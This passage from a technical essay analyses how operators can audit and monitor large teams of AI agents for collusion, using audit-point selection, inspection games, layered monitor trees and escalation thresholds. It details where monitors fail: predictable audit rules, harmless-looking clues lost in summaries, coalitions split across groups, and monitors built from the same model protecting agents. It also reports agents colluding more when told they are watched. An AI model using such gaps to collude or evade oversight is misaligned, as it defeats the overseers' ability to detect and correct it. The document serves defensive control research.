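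On the benchmark, the filter selected 29 percent of the actions that a full audit would read. At that rate, the filter offsets only about a 3.5-fold increase in items. A team producing 100,000 items a day would still need about 29,000 thorough checks, far more than the 1,000 available. The rate should be lower in a team where most work is harmless.

### Choosing audit points by their influence

A filter selects items by their content, whereas *BRA-Audit* selects them by their position in the team's work. It represents a run as a dependency graph, in which each node is an output, such as a message or the result of a tool call, and an arrow leads from one output to another if the second used the first. Its audits start from the last outputs that passed.

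After each round of work, the method calculates a weight for every output:

weight = rounds since the agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

An output has a high weight if nobody has checked its author for a while and many other outputs build on it. An output's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all earlier outputs that reach it without passing through an audit point. The method is designed to reduce the total exposure of all outputs.

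Finding the best set of audit points would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so the method chooses them greedily. It picks the output whose audit would reduce total exposure the most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up its budget.

Suppose the coordinator on the booking website writes a plan. The database change and the page code depend on the plan, the tests depend on both, and the final report depends on the tests. Auditors checked every agent last round except the page worker, whose last audit was three rounds ago.

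| Output | Rounds since audit | 1 + dependent outputs | Weight | Reduction if audited first | Reduction after the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 | – |
| Database change | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Page code | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Tests | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 14 |
| Final report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Total exposure starts at 66. Auditing the plan reduces it by 20, because the plan's weight of 5 no longer counts towards the four outputs that depend on it. Auditing the tests first would reduce it by 19, by removing the weights of the plan, database change, page code and tests from the report's exposure. After the plan is audited, its weight no longer counts towards the report, so auditing the tests would reduce total exposure by only 14. The second audit therefore goes to the page code, which reduces total exposure by 18, to 28. If the page worker's last audit had also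 been one round ago, the page code would have a weight of 3 and the second audit would go to the tests.

The tests can build on the page code once the auditor approves it. If the auditor rejects the code, the system blocks it, rolls back the affected work, has the agent redo it, and audits the new version before the tests begin. The plan has already passed, so the team does not have to start over.

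The final report gets no reduction because nothing depends on it. The method makes an exception in the last round by always auditing the agent that produces the final result. But a payment in the middle of a run may do serious harm even if nothing depends on it, so an operator would need to include possible damage in the weights.

In the experiments, 20 percent of the agents had instructions to give other agents false claims or corrupted results. The first set of tasks required agents to coordinate over a network, for example by choosing a leader. The token counts below include the tokens agents used to do the tasks.

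| Method | Average score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No corrupted agents, no audits | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Corrupted agents, no audits | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent, checks built from written requirements | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent, audits by round | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard, monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| Audit points chosen by exposure | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard, agents inspect each other | 0.836 | 65.8 |
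| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76.1 |

Auditing at the chosen points restored the team's normal score with 17 percent fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28 percent fewer than debate, though both scored higher. On a set of reasoning questions, it raised accuracy under attack from 39 percent to 86 percent, compared with 89 percent for PeerGuard and 93 percent for debate. TrinityGuard, the closest rival, also reached 86 percent on these questions with nearly the same number of tokens, so the method's advantage over it depends on the task.

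The method also worked in teams of four, eight and sixteen agents, with scores of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.78. The largest team used 102,800 tokens, more than five times as many as the smallest. At every size, the same team would have used about half as many tokens without an attack or audits. The tokens used for protection and repair therefore grew roughly in proportion to those used for the teams' own work. However, the number of corrupted agents also grew with the team, so these tests didn't cover a coalition that stays small as the team grows.

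Most of the benefit came from the first audits. On the reasoning questions, the score was 0.760 when the method audited 20 percent of the candidate outputs, 0.860 at 40 percent and 0.893 at 100 percent. With more audits, the team found errors earlier and had less work to redo, but total token use still rose from 6,900 to 11,300. Auditing every output also led to false alarms in 12 to 16 percent of clean runs, compared with about 5 or 6 percent when 40 percent of outputs were audited.

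*BRA-Audit* tests whether auditors can stop corrupted information from spreading through a team, but it does not test deliberate collusion. The paper calls agents malicious even if they only pass on an honest mistake. Its scores measure whether the team still completes its task, so two agents that did something forbidden while completing the task correctly would not lower the score. The graph also has to contain every link between agents, including any private channel that a coalition uses.

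### When agents can predict the rule

A filter with fixed rules checks some kinds of items and skips others. If a coalition knows which kinds are skipped, it can keep its plan in those items, and the filter will catch none of it, even if it would otherwise catch nearly everything. Choosing audit points greedily has a similar weakness, because anyone with the dependency graph and the audit records could calculate where the next audits will fall.

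An inspection game is a model of this contest, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose an agent gains g by misbehaving, loses L if someone catches it and has a probability P of being caught. Behaving well is the better choice if

P·L > g.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same condition for companies deciding whether to obey data protection rules. Its auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls with a catch rate of 0.8, so a faulty control has a 32 percent chance of being found in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three annual audits.

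In the running example, P is the detection probability from random sampling. To deter a coalition in the team of ten, the loss must be more than 1.2 times the gain. In the team of 100, it must be nearly seven times the gain under linear growth and about 33 times under steep growth. An operator that lets coverage fall as the team grows therefore needs increasingly harsh penalties to deter the same attempt.

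Harsher penalties can also weaken the auditor's motivation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a model that solves problems and a second model that audits it. Suppose the solver gains 2 points by misbehaving and loses 10 if caught. It does equally well by behaving or misbehaving when the auditor checks 20 percent of the time. If the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 10 for each catch, it does equally well by checking or not checking when the solver misbehaves 10 percent of the time. These rates are the game's equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

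If the penalty doubles to 20 points, the equilibrium audit rate drops to 10 percent. The solver still misbehaves 10 percent of the time, because the misconduct rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

An operator can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits find nothing for long periods. In the example, any fixed rate above 20 percent would deter the solver completely at the original penalty. The agents also have to know the rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) contrasts audits that everyone can observe with hidden ones, where agents respond to what they believe the rate is, and that belief may be too low. It therefore makes sense to announce the rate but never which items will be audited.

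This is the main argument for reserving part of the budget for random checks. The next table assumes 1,000 thorough checks a day, a free filter and 20 telling items. If an attempt is one the filter can recognise, the filter passes on half of its telling items when it has the whole budget, and proportionally fewer when it has less.

| Share of budget for random checks | Filter can recognise the attempt, 100 agents | Filter ignores it, 10 agents | Filter ignores it, 100 agents |
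|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 28% | 3% |
| 50% | 99% | 56% | 8% |
| 100% | 15% | 81% | 15% |

A reserve of 20 percent barely reduces detection of attempts the filter can recognise. It offers useful protection in the small team but little in the large one. The figures for recognisable attempts are again a best case.

The experiments with *BRA-Audit* also suggest that randomly placed audits can keep most of the benefit of chosen ones. With the same number of audits, random placement scored 0.820 on the reasoning questions and 0.821 on a research task, compared with 0.860 and 0.902 for chosen audit points. Random placement achieved about 91 and 85 percent of the improvement that chosen points gave over having no audits.

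The random checks can be more frequent for some types of item than for others. Suppose a coalition loses 100 points if caught, but gains 10 from a forged payment or half a point from any other bad item. If each attempt leaves one telling item and the catch rate is 0.8, deterring the coalition requires checking just over 12.5 percent of payments and 0.625 percent of everything else. With 2,000 payments among 100,000 items a day, that takes about 860 daily checks, compared with 12,500 if everything were checked at the higher rate. This targeting still works if the agents know the rates, because no type of item is worth the risk.

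*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for several settings but leaves open what happens when checks are unreliable, as they are when a monitor misses one in five telling items.

Random checks can also reveal what a filter misses. The Purdue rules improved because the researchers already knew which runs were harmful. In a working team, nobody knows this in advance, so a harmful item that the filter misses can't be used to improve it unless someone reads that item for another reason.

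### Whether penalties deter AI agents

In the inspection game, agents respond to the prospect of a loss, but an AI agent has no salary to lose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible equivalents, such as lower rewards during training or the loss of a communication channel or tool, with harsher measures for repeated violations. If a model's weights don't change between tasks, a penalty can influence it only through the text it reads. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use "incentive" narrowly to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

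Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, takes it for granted that agents respond to rewards and asks how large a team should be. Each of n agents chooses how much effort to make. The operator sees only the team's total effort plus random error, and pays each agent a fixed amount plus a share b of the measured total. The variance of the error is G(n)σ², where G grows faster than in proportion to the team. Agents dislike uncertain pay, to a degree r, so the operator has to compensate them for the error. The best share is

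b = q / (1 + r·c·G(n)·σ²),

where q is the value of a unit of output and c reflects how costly effort is. As the team grows, the measurement becomes less reliable and the best reward for effort becomes weaker.

With G(n) = n² and r·c·σ² = 0.01, the best team has ten agents, and b is half of q. In a team of 100, b would be less than 1 percent of q, and the agents would make so little effort that the team would earn only a fifth as much as the team of ten. If the measurement error σ² quadrupled, the operator should cut the team from ten agents to five and leave b unchanged. When G is a power of n, changes in measurement error affect only the best team size. Ray therefore recommends adjusting a team's size before its rewards. A supervising agent that reduces the error allows a larger team, but it also needs an incentive to do its job.

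The advice to keep a team small when nobody can measure its work well is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that error grows faster than team size, which Ray does not test. The model also assumes that the agents are identical, and that they are averse to risk because a low payoff might use up an agent's budget and shut it down. Its agents choose their effort separately and never collude, so the model is about laziness in large teams and offers only indirect guidance on collusion.

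Direct evidence that warnings deter AI agents is weak. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which telling agents that their behaviour or thoughts would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents with a subtle prompt to collude colluded significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, though their written reasoning looked hardly more collusive. An announced audit rate may therefore deter agents much less in practice than in the inspection game.

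Training has a stronger effect. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small programming model together with an auditor, adjusting the rewards as both changed, and reduced false answers by up to 52 percent. However, penalising wrong results can fail to make agents check the evidence. In the game that *PROVE* (2026) studies, agents should accept a result only when they have seen evidence for it. The underlying model is right about 87 percent of the time, so an agent that accepts everything is usually right. A penalty for wrong results then needs a weight of about 11 to make checking worthwhile, and the required weight grows without limit as the agents improve. Penalising agents for skipping the check would avoid this problem.

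Teams built from copies of one model are particularly hard to retrain. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, study a team that earns a shared reward for finished tasks and loses it when a witness reports a task as unsafe. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent. Let B be the total reward for the unsafe tasks, D the total expected fine if everyone stays silent, k the number of witnesses to each task and p the chance that an agent stays silent. If all agents share one policy but act independently, the expected reward is

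B·p^k − D·p.

Reporting everything is best for the team as soon as D exceeds B. But training changes behaviour in small steps, and when nearly everyone is silent, one agent's report loses the team the whole reward for a task. A slight increase in reporting therefore makes the team worse off until D exceeds k·B, where k is the number of witnesses. With four witnesses, the fines may have to be four times the level at which full reporting becomes better than full silence. For B = 1 and D = 1.5, such a team will drift towards complete silence if it stays silent more than 72 percent of the time, even though full reporting would earn it more.

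Dividing the agents into groups that learn separately can reduce the expected fines needed to retrain them. The auditor fixes every agent's audit rate in advance and makes the expected fines for one group high enough that its agents learn to report whatever the others do. Their reports stop some of the unsafe tasks, so the remaining groups have less to gain from silence and smaller fines are enough to change their behaviour. In tests with small neural networks, this approach lowered the completion rate for unsafe tasks by 42 percentage points compared with another targeted plan on the same budget. However, only 22 of 192 runs almost eliminated unsafe tasks while completing at least 90 percent of legitimate ones. The networks were also far simpler than language models, and the auditor could always tell whether an agent had kept silent.

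An operator that rents a model usually can't train it, so its available sanctions are pausing an agent, closing a channel or removing a tool. These limit the damage even if they don't deter agents. They still depend on detecting attempted misbehavior, so the operator should set the audit budget by the detection probability it needs, without counting on deterrence.

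## Monitors arranged in layers

At the running example's rate, a team of 1,000 agents produces about 5.2 million tokens every 15 minutes, which is too much for one monitor. A monitoring tree divides the reading. Each monitor at the bottom reads the complete record of a few agents and writes a summary. Monitors on the next level read those summaries and write their own, and a human auditor reads the top-level summary. Investigators of the July 2026 incident nested AI analysts in a similar way.

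If each monitor oversees a group of ten, a team of 1,000 agents needs 100 monitors at the bottom, ten in the middle and one at the top, for a total of 111 on three levels. A team of 10,000 needs 1,111 monitors on four levels. A complete tree for n agents in groups of s has (n − 1)/(s − 1) monitors, so the number of monitors grows in proportion to the size of the team.

Suppose every summary is a tenth as long as the material it covers. In 15 minutes, a bottom monitor reads about 52,000 tokens from its ten agents and writes a 5,200-token summary. A middle monitor receives ten such summaries, so it also reads about 52,000 tokens, and so does the top monitor. Adding agents doesn't increase how much any one monitor reads, and all the monitors together read only 11 percent more than the agents wrote.

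Layering the monitors loses detail. Bottom monitors receive 5,200 tokens about each agent, middle monitors 520, and the top monitor 52, or about a tenth of one item. The auditor still receives roughly 4,000 words every 15 minutes, which take about 15 minutes to read, so in practice the last summary would have to be much shorter.

### What each level loses

Suppose a bottom monitor spots a warning sign, and each of three levels includes it in its summary with probability 0.9. The sign reaches the auditor with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent. To deliver 95 percent of signs, each level would have to keep 98.3 percent. If an attempt leaves two signs and the monitors drop them independently, at least one arrives 93 percent of the time. But a monitor that rates one sign as unimportant will probably drop similar ones too.

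*ConCise* (2026), a paper on shortening the notes that AI systems keep during a long search, uses information theory to explain why such losses accumulate. If a new summary draws only on the previous summary and unrelated new material, it can't contain more information about an old fact than the previous summary did. Likewise, a higher level in a tree can't restore what a lower level has dropped. If entries are added to a record but never rewritten, each fact is compressed only once.

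Experiments support this. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in 56 artificial worlds and graded the notes agents left for their successors fact by fact. Every model lost knowledge in the handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record eliminated that part of the loss. A monitoring tree can't fully adopt this remedy, because the top monitor would have to read all 5.2 million tokens.

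The rate of 0.9 is an assumption, and the true figure probably depends on the monitors' instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message down a chain. The original agents were told to be as accurate as possible, and their accuracy vanished without that instruction. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which used chains of translations, found that tighter prompts and less random word choice reduced distortion but didn't eliminate it. Longer summaries don't always help. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026), smaller models matched larger ones in summaries of under 300 words but struggled to use more than 500 words well, so a monitor that runs on a small model may waste the extra space.

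An operator can also reduce the number of levels by making the groups larger. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, analysed a similar trade-off in firms. He drew on psychology experiments in which each person reproduced the previous person's version of a story or drawing. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 copies.

In Williamson's model, each manager supervises s people, and only a share α of output survives each level of management. Adding a level multiplies the workforce by s but output by only α·s. Output per worker therefore falls with every level but wages don't, so further growth eventually becomes unprofitable. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, notes that the model assumes this loss without explaining it.

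Williamson also considered the possibility that managers lose more control when they supervise more people, with α = e^(−ks²), where α is the survival rate per level and s is the group size. The table applies this idea to 1,000 agents under three assumptions, all of which give a rate of 0.9 for groups of ten. For other group sizes, the first assumption keeps the rate at 0.9, the second changes it to 0.9^(s/10), and the third uses Williamson's formula, which gives 0.9^((s/10)²).

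| Group size | Levels | Monitors | Signs that arrive, same loss per level | Loss grows with group size | Williamson's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 334 | 59% | 81% | 92% |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 81% | 51% | 12% |

The best group size therefore depends on how quickly a monitor's summaries deteriorate as it reads about more agents. Operators can measure this by planting warning signs in old logs and counting how many reach the top. They could also run a second, separate tree of monitors, which would double the amount of reading. If the two trees drop signs independently, at least one delivers a given sign 93 percent of the time. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* explored dual hierarchies as a remedy for Williamson's problem, using simulated organisations with three to 11 levels.

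A growing firm can tolerate some loss of efficiency, because ten times as many workers still produce nine times as much. But higher total output doesn't help an auditor find one small coalition, and each level of monitors lowers the chance that signs of the coalition reach the auditor.

### Coalitions that span several groups

The discussion so far has assumed that a bottom monitor can recognise the warning sign on its own. But collusion can often be seen only when someone compares two agents' records, and in a large tree two colluders seldom share a bottom monitor. In a tree of 1,000 agents, each agent has 999 possible partners: nine in its own group of ten, 90 elsewhere in the same hundred, and 900 that share only the top monitor with it.

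Suppose two colluders each leave one clue, and any monitor that sees both clues recognises the collusion. If the clues look suspicious, each might have a 0.9 probability of being kept in a level's summary. If they look harmless, they may be kept no more often than other details, and a summary a tenth as long as its source might keep one detail in ten.

| Where the two records meet | Share of random pairs | Both clues arrive, suspicious | Both clues arrive, harmless-looking |
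|---|---|---|---|
| Same bottom monitor | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Same middle monitor | 9.0% | 81% | 1% |
| Top monitor only | 90.1% | 66% | 0.01% |
| Average over all pairs | | 67% | 1% |

The tree works reasonably well for clues that look suspicious. When clues look harmless, it detects almost nothing except pairs that happen to share a bottom monitor. The clues to the rigged payment test on the booking website look harmless, so a summary would probably report that all payment tests passed and leave out which sample data the test worker used.

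Larger coalitions are more likely to have at least two members under the same monitor. If ten colluders are scattered at random among the 1,000 agents, at least two share a group of ten about 34 percent of the time, though that group's monitor still sees only part of the plan.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example from customer service in which three departments each have their own monitor. The technical department passes 19 percent of its cases to senior specialists, compared with the usual 18 percent, and the accounts department sends 24 percent to a manager, compared with the usual 25 percent. Every monitor reports normal operation, but cases that involve both billing and technology circulate among the departments, and five agents handle each one when one or two would be enough. The example is about waste, but a coalition that kept each department's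 figures near normal would be just as hard to detect.

### Bringing related evidence together

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to group agents by how often they message each other. A program counts the messages between each pair and divides the agents into groups of ten, with as few messages as possible between groups. If this put 60 percent of colluding pairs under the same bottom monitor, the detection rate for harmless-looking clues would rise from 1 percent to about 60 percent, with no extra reading by the monitors. The program needs to repeat the count as the work changes. It can't account for a channel that is missing from the log, and it will separate colluders who coordinate through a shared file unless it also counts file access.

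A coordinator belongs in no single group, because it talks to everyone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a coordinator that gives each part of a harmful task to a different worker, so that no worker's transcript shows the harm. The coordinator's own transcript contains every request, so it is the natural one to monitor. Giving that transcript to all 100 bottom monitors would add about 10 percent to their reading. Monitoring the coordinator doesn't help against two workers who make their plan without it.

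An operator can reshuffle agents among monitors at random without knowing which agents communicate. With 1,000 agents in groups of ten, regrouped every 15 minutes, two given agents share a monitor at least once during a day with probability 1 − (1 − 9/999)^96, or about 58 percent. This helps only if the pair leaves evidence in nearly every window. If two agents exchange one message and act once, the chance that they share a monitor at that time is 0.9 percent. An operator could regroup the agents and reread the same window several times, but each grouping puts an agent with only nine others, so covering every pair takes at least 111 readings of the window's full record. Reshuffling also gives monitors less time to learn what is normal for the agents they watch.

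A separate monitor could read only the messages that cross between groups. In OpenAI's group of 10,000 mathematical agents, each agent sent about three messages an hour. At that rate, 1,000 agents send about 750 messages in 15 minutes, or 375,000 tokens at 500 tokens each. If agents are grouped at random, nearly all of these messages cross between groups. If grouping agents by contact keeps 80 percent of messages within groups, the traffic monitor has about 75,000 tokens to read, not much more than the other monitors, so the two remedies work well together. The traffic monitor doesn't see what agents did, so it also needs a list of the files and tools used by agents from more than one group.

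Monitors can also pass on raw excerpts, so that the top monitor can judge an ambiguous phrase from its exact wording. But excerpts take up space. A bottom monitor with 5,200 tokens would fill half its summary by quoting just five of its roughly 104 items in full. It will choose the items that look most suspicious, so a clue that looks harmless still won't reach the top monitor.

For a team with good logs, the best starting point looks like grouping agents by who they contact and adding a traffic monitor. Reshuffling some of the groups would make it harder for colluding agents to rely on staying in different groups.

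### Summaries at Anthropic

Anthropic used a two-level tree to look for misuse after it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain that a single click on a website button doesn't show whether it is a harmless test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

A model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user intended and what happened in the real world. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and write a second summary that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions. Human reviewers start with this second summary. If they agree that it points to misuse, they read the cited interactions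 and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

Staff compared the first-level summaries with the originals on a four-point scale. They judged 96 percent accurate enough to decide whether there was harm and 98 percent complete enough. Summaries can also reveal kinds of misuse that the system's instructions don't list. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

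If three levels each kept 98 percent of the signs, about 94 percent would reach the auditor. That would be optimistic for collusion, because raters asked whether a summary contained everything important, and a colluder's clue may seem important only next to another agent's record. Anthropic also knew which interactions belonged together because they came from the same user, whereas an auditor looking for a coalition has to work out which agents belong together. The researchers call the second-level summaries highly reliable but give no figures. Reviewers opened the originals only after a worrying summary, so they could find false alarms far more easily than harmful patterns that the summary had left out.

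### Ledgers for many later checks

Auditors often learn what to look for only after an agent has finished its work. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid rereading every transcript for each new rule. A writer model reads a transcript once, without knowing any of the rules, and produces a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, and scores from 1 to 10 how likely it is that the agent broke the rule.

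The researchers used 900 transcripts from three benchmarks, which covered office tasks with hidden side tasks, customer service in shops and airlines, and telephone support. Scripts determined from the logs whether each agent had broken each rule. The same small model, Gemma-4-12B, served as both writer and reader. As reader, it was significantly more accurate with narrative ledgers than with full transcripts on four of the eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

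The rules most relevant to collusion combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user did not mention. On the office tasks, the ledger reader reached an AUROC of 0.777 on these rules. With the full transcripts, the same small model reached 0.706 and a larger one 0.713. With false alarms held to 10 percent, the ledger reader caught 60 percent of violations and the larger model 45 percent. Most of the improvement came from the single rule about email recipients, so it may not extend to other combinations. The ledger seems to help by organising the facts, since the small model did about as well with the full transcript when it had to list the relevant actions first.

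Costs depend on how often auditors return to the record. Let W be the tokens needed to write a ledger, R the tokens for one check of the transcript and L the tokens for one check of the ledger. The ledger is cheaper once the number of checks exceeds

W / (R − L).

For the office tasks, W is about 32,000, R about 30,000 and L about 2,100, which gives a break-even point of 1.1 checks, so the ledger saves tokens overall from the second check onward. Eight checks took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with ledgers and 240,000 without. If auditors know all their rules in advance, they can check them all in one reading, and most of the saving disappears.

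Ledgers did worse on the kinds of evidence that collusion tends to leave. On two rules that required judging the content of a message, the model's AUROC was 0.127 lower with ledgers than with transcripts. On tasks where agents operated a computer, its AUROC was 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 with transcripts, because the evidence was in long files and command outputs. In the telephone-support tasks, where customers also took actions, ledgers often failed to record who had done what. This caused most of the false alarms on one rule and would be a serious defect when monitoring an agent team.

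Details such as recipients, amounts and file names matter for matching agents across groups, because a shared file may be the only link between two records. Narrative ledgers kept such a detail next to its action 71 percent of the time. Ledgers with fixed sections did so 30 percent of the time, or 57 percent after the writer received extra training. If both colluders' records must keep the detail and the omissions are independent, a program could match them 50 percent of the time with narrative ledgers, but only 9 percent with fixed-section ledgers from a writer without the extra training.

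Narrative ledgers had a target length of about 1,100 tokens each, while the office transcripts had a median length of 27,800 tokens, or about 80 minutes of one agent's work in the running example. A middle monitor could read the ledgers for all 100 of its agents in one pass of 110,000 tokens, with each transcript compressed only once. The tree would still need another way to connect the 90 percent of agent pairs whose records come together only at the top monitor, such as a program that searches all 1,000 ledgers for shared files and recipients.

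Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original transcripts, because a fact left out of a ledger will be absent from every later check. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer.

### Supervising the supervisors

In a tree, the auditor depends on 111 monitors, and someone has to check them too. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) asked whether the need to check supervisors limits a firm's size. In their model, the owner supervises the top managers, who supervise those below them. Workers and supervisors work harder when a superior is more likely to check on them.

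Their answer, as Mookherjee presents it, depends on whether people can predict the checks. If supervision is random, each supervisor can keep more than one subordinate working. An arrangement that is profitable with one level can then be repeated on every level, and the firm can grow without limit. If subordinates know when someone is watching, they work only during those hours. Getting 100 people to work half of each week then takes 50 person-weeks of supervision per week. The supervisors must be watched for just as long, and so must each level above them, until the owner has to provide 50 person-weeks of supervision but has only one available.

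The motive in this model applies poorly to AI monitors, most of which don't need wages to keep reading, but its point about random checks applies well. Suppose each middle monitor picks one of its ten groups at random in every 15-minute window, rereads the raw record and compares it with the bottom monitor's summary. That adds about 10 percent to the total reading. A bottom monitor that left out evidence in every window would almost certainly be checked within a day, while one that did so only once would have a 90 percent chance of not being checked in that window.

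The model's prediction of unlimited growth does not carry over to AI monitors, because it assumes that supervisors report honestly and that nothing else gets lost between levels. Qian later restored a limit by assuming that every supervisor's lack of effort directly reduces the firm's revenue. Mookherjee objects that this leaves the loss unexplained. In a monitoring tree, loss occurs because higher monitors receive only what the summaries from below contain. Williamson's assumption that losses accumulate across levels therefore fits AI monitors better than it fits many firms. His assumption that salaries rise with each level fits less well, because a top monitor can run on the same AI model at the same price as a bottom one.

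### When monitors side with the agents

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, dropped the assumption that reports are honest. In one of his examples, an engineer samples a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. An engineer with a fixed salary and no private dealings with the worker has no reason to lie. But the worker can return a good report with a favour that the owner can't see. In the extreme case where the owner observes only that the goods arrived, the engineer's report is worthless.

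Favours need not involve money. Tirole mentions foremen who protect their workers in return for a quiet workshop, and officials who later get jobs with the contractors they supervised. These arrangements depend on trust that builds over time, so he sees benefits in rotating supervisors and using outside auditors, though he concedes that these need watching too.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports its findings from one who accepts a payment to stop looking. An operator can guard against the second problem by logging which records each monitor opens. Misreporting is harder to detect, because the log shows that the monitor read the evidence but not why the monitor omitted it from its report.

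With AI monitors, some conditions for these deals are easy to remove. The operator can start each monitor fresh for every window, assign it to different agents and give it no way to send them messages. It then has no shared history with them and nothing to gain from future favours. The agents' text still reaches the monitor, so Nagarajan and colleagues told their reader to ignore any instructions inside a record.

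Tirole's remedies fail when the monitors and agents are copies of the same model. Two copies that tend to protect each other can do so without a deal, and moving monitors around only replaces one copy with another. If the whole tree uses the same model, every level, including the random rereading, can have that tendency and the same blind spots.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studies whether models judge their own work too leniently. A model rates an action or a piece of code from 0 to 10. The researchers present the work without an author, as something the model has just produced in the same response, or as its output from an earlier turn. In control tests they change only this framing, so a difference in ratings can't come from a difference in quality. A monitor in a tree normally receives the transcript as somebody else's, which is closest to the version without an author. Operators should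 keep presenting transcripts this way and avoid asking an agent to summarise its own conduct.

If an operator has only a few monitors built on a different model, they are more useful for rereading randomly chosen raw records than for sitting at the top. A monitor at the top would read only summaries written by the monitors it is supposed to check. Mookherjee describes a similar extension of Tirole's model, in which outside auditors check the reports of inside auditors who may be colluding with the workers.

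Overlapping supervision can help with both monitor collusion and coalitions across groups. Mookherjee contrasts two models of growing firms. In one, by Datta, the firm adds levels, and contradictions between reports from different levels expose dishonest supervisors. Such contradictions become less likely as the firm grows, so collusion limits its size. In the other, by Tsumagari, the firm grows horizontally and neighbouring supervisors have overlapping responsibilities. The owner compares their reports, so collusion doesn't limit the firm's size.

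The operator of a monitoring tree could have two bottom monitors from different model families read each transcript, with the agents grouped differently for each family. A program or middle monitor could then look for facts that appear in only one of the two summaries. This would double the reading at the bottom and raise the chance that two random agents share a bottom monitor from 0.9 to about 1.8 percent. That chance is still so low that the second grouping should also be based on contact between agents, for example through shared files if the first grouping used messages.

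## Escalation thresholds and human review

When monitors score every item, human reading time becomes the limit. In the running example, auditors can read 50 alerts a day, whether the team has ten agents or 100. As the team grows, the operator has to raise the escalation threshold to keep alerts at 50 a day, so the monitors catch a smaller share of telling items.

### Choosing a threshold

Items that point to a real problem usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. A lower threshold therefore raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. As Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, both rates are 100 percent for a detector that flags everything and zero for one that flags nothing.

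*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper about monitors that read agents' activations, treats the choice as an optimisation problem. If R₁(t) is the catch rate and R₀(t) the false alarm rate at threshold t, the operator looks for the t that

maximises R₁(t), subject to R₀(t) ≤ α,

where α is the false alarm budget. Alternatively, the operator can put a value on each catch and a cost on each false alarm, and maximise the difference. That requires a price for a missed collusion attempt, which few operators could name. The budget version only requires knowing how much people can read. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes, review capacity is what fixes α in practice. With room for 50 alerts among N items a day, α is about 50/N.

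The budget has to cover all the monitors together. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, gives an example in which seven detectors, each with a threshold set for 10 percent false alarms, together send 47 percent of cases to review. If ten monitors each watch ten of the 100 agents, each can escalate only five alerts a day.

Coarse scores can make a strict audit budget impossible to meet. Suppose a language model rates items from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless item in 1,000. If a team produces 100,000 items a day, about 100 harmless ones get the top score. If auditors have time to review only 50 items, no threshold can narrow the list to that number. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a system that warns of agent failures, reports a similar problem at a much looser budget of 10 percent. In 25 of 48 test runs, the system raised no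 alerts because too many successful agents had reached the highest risk level. The operator needs a monitor with finer scores or a second check that ranks the tied items.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if bad items are rare enough. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags about 10,000 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. People who ignore how rare the disease is and assume the chance is 99 percent commit the base-rate fallacy.

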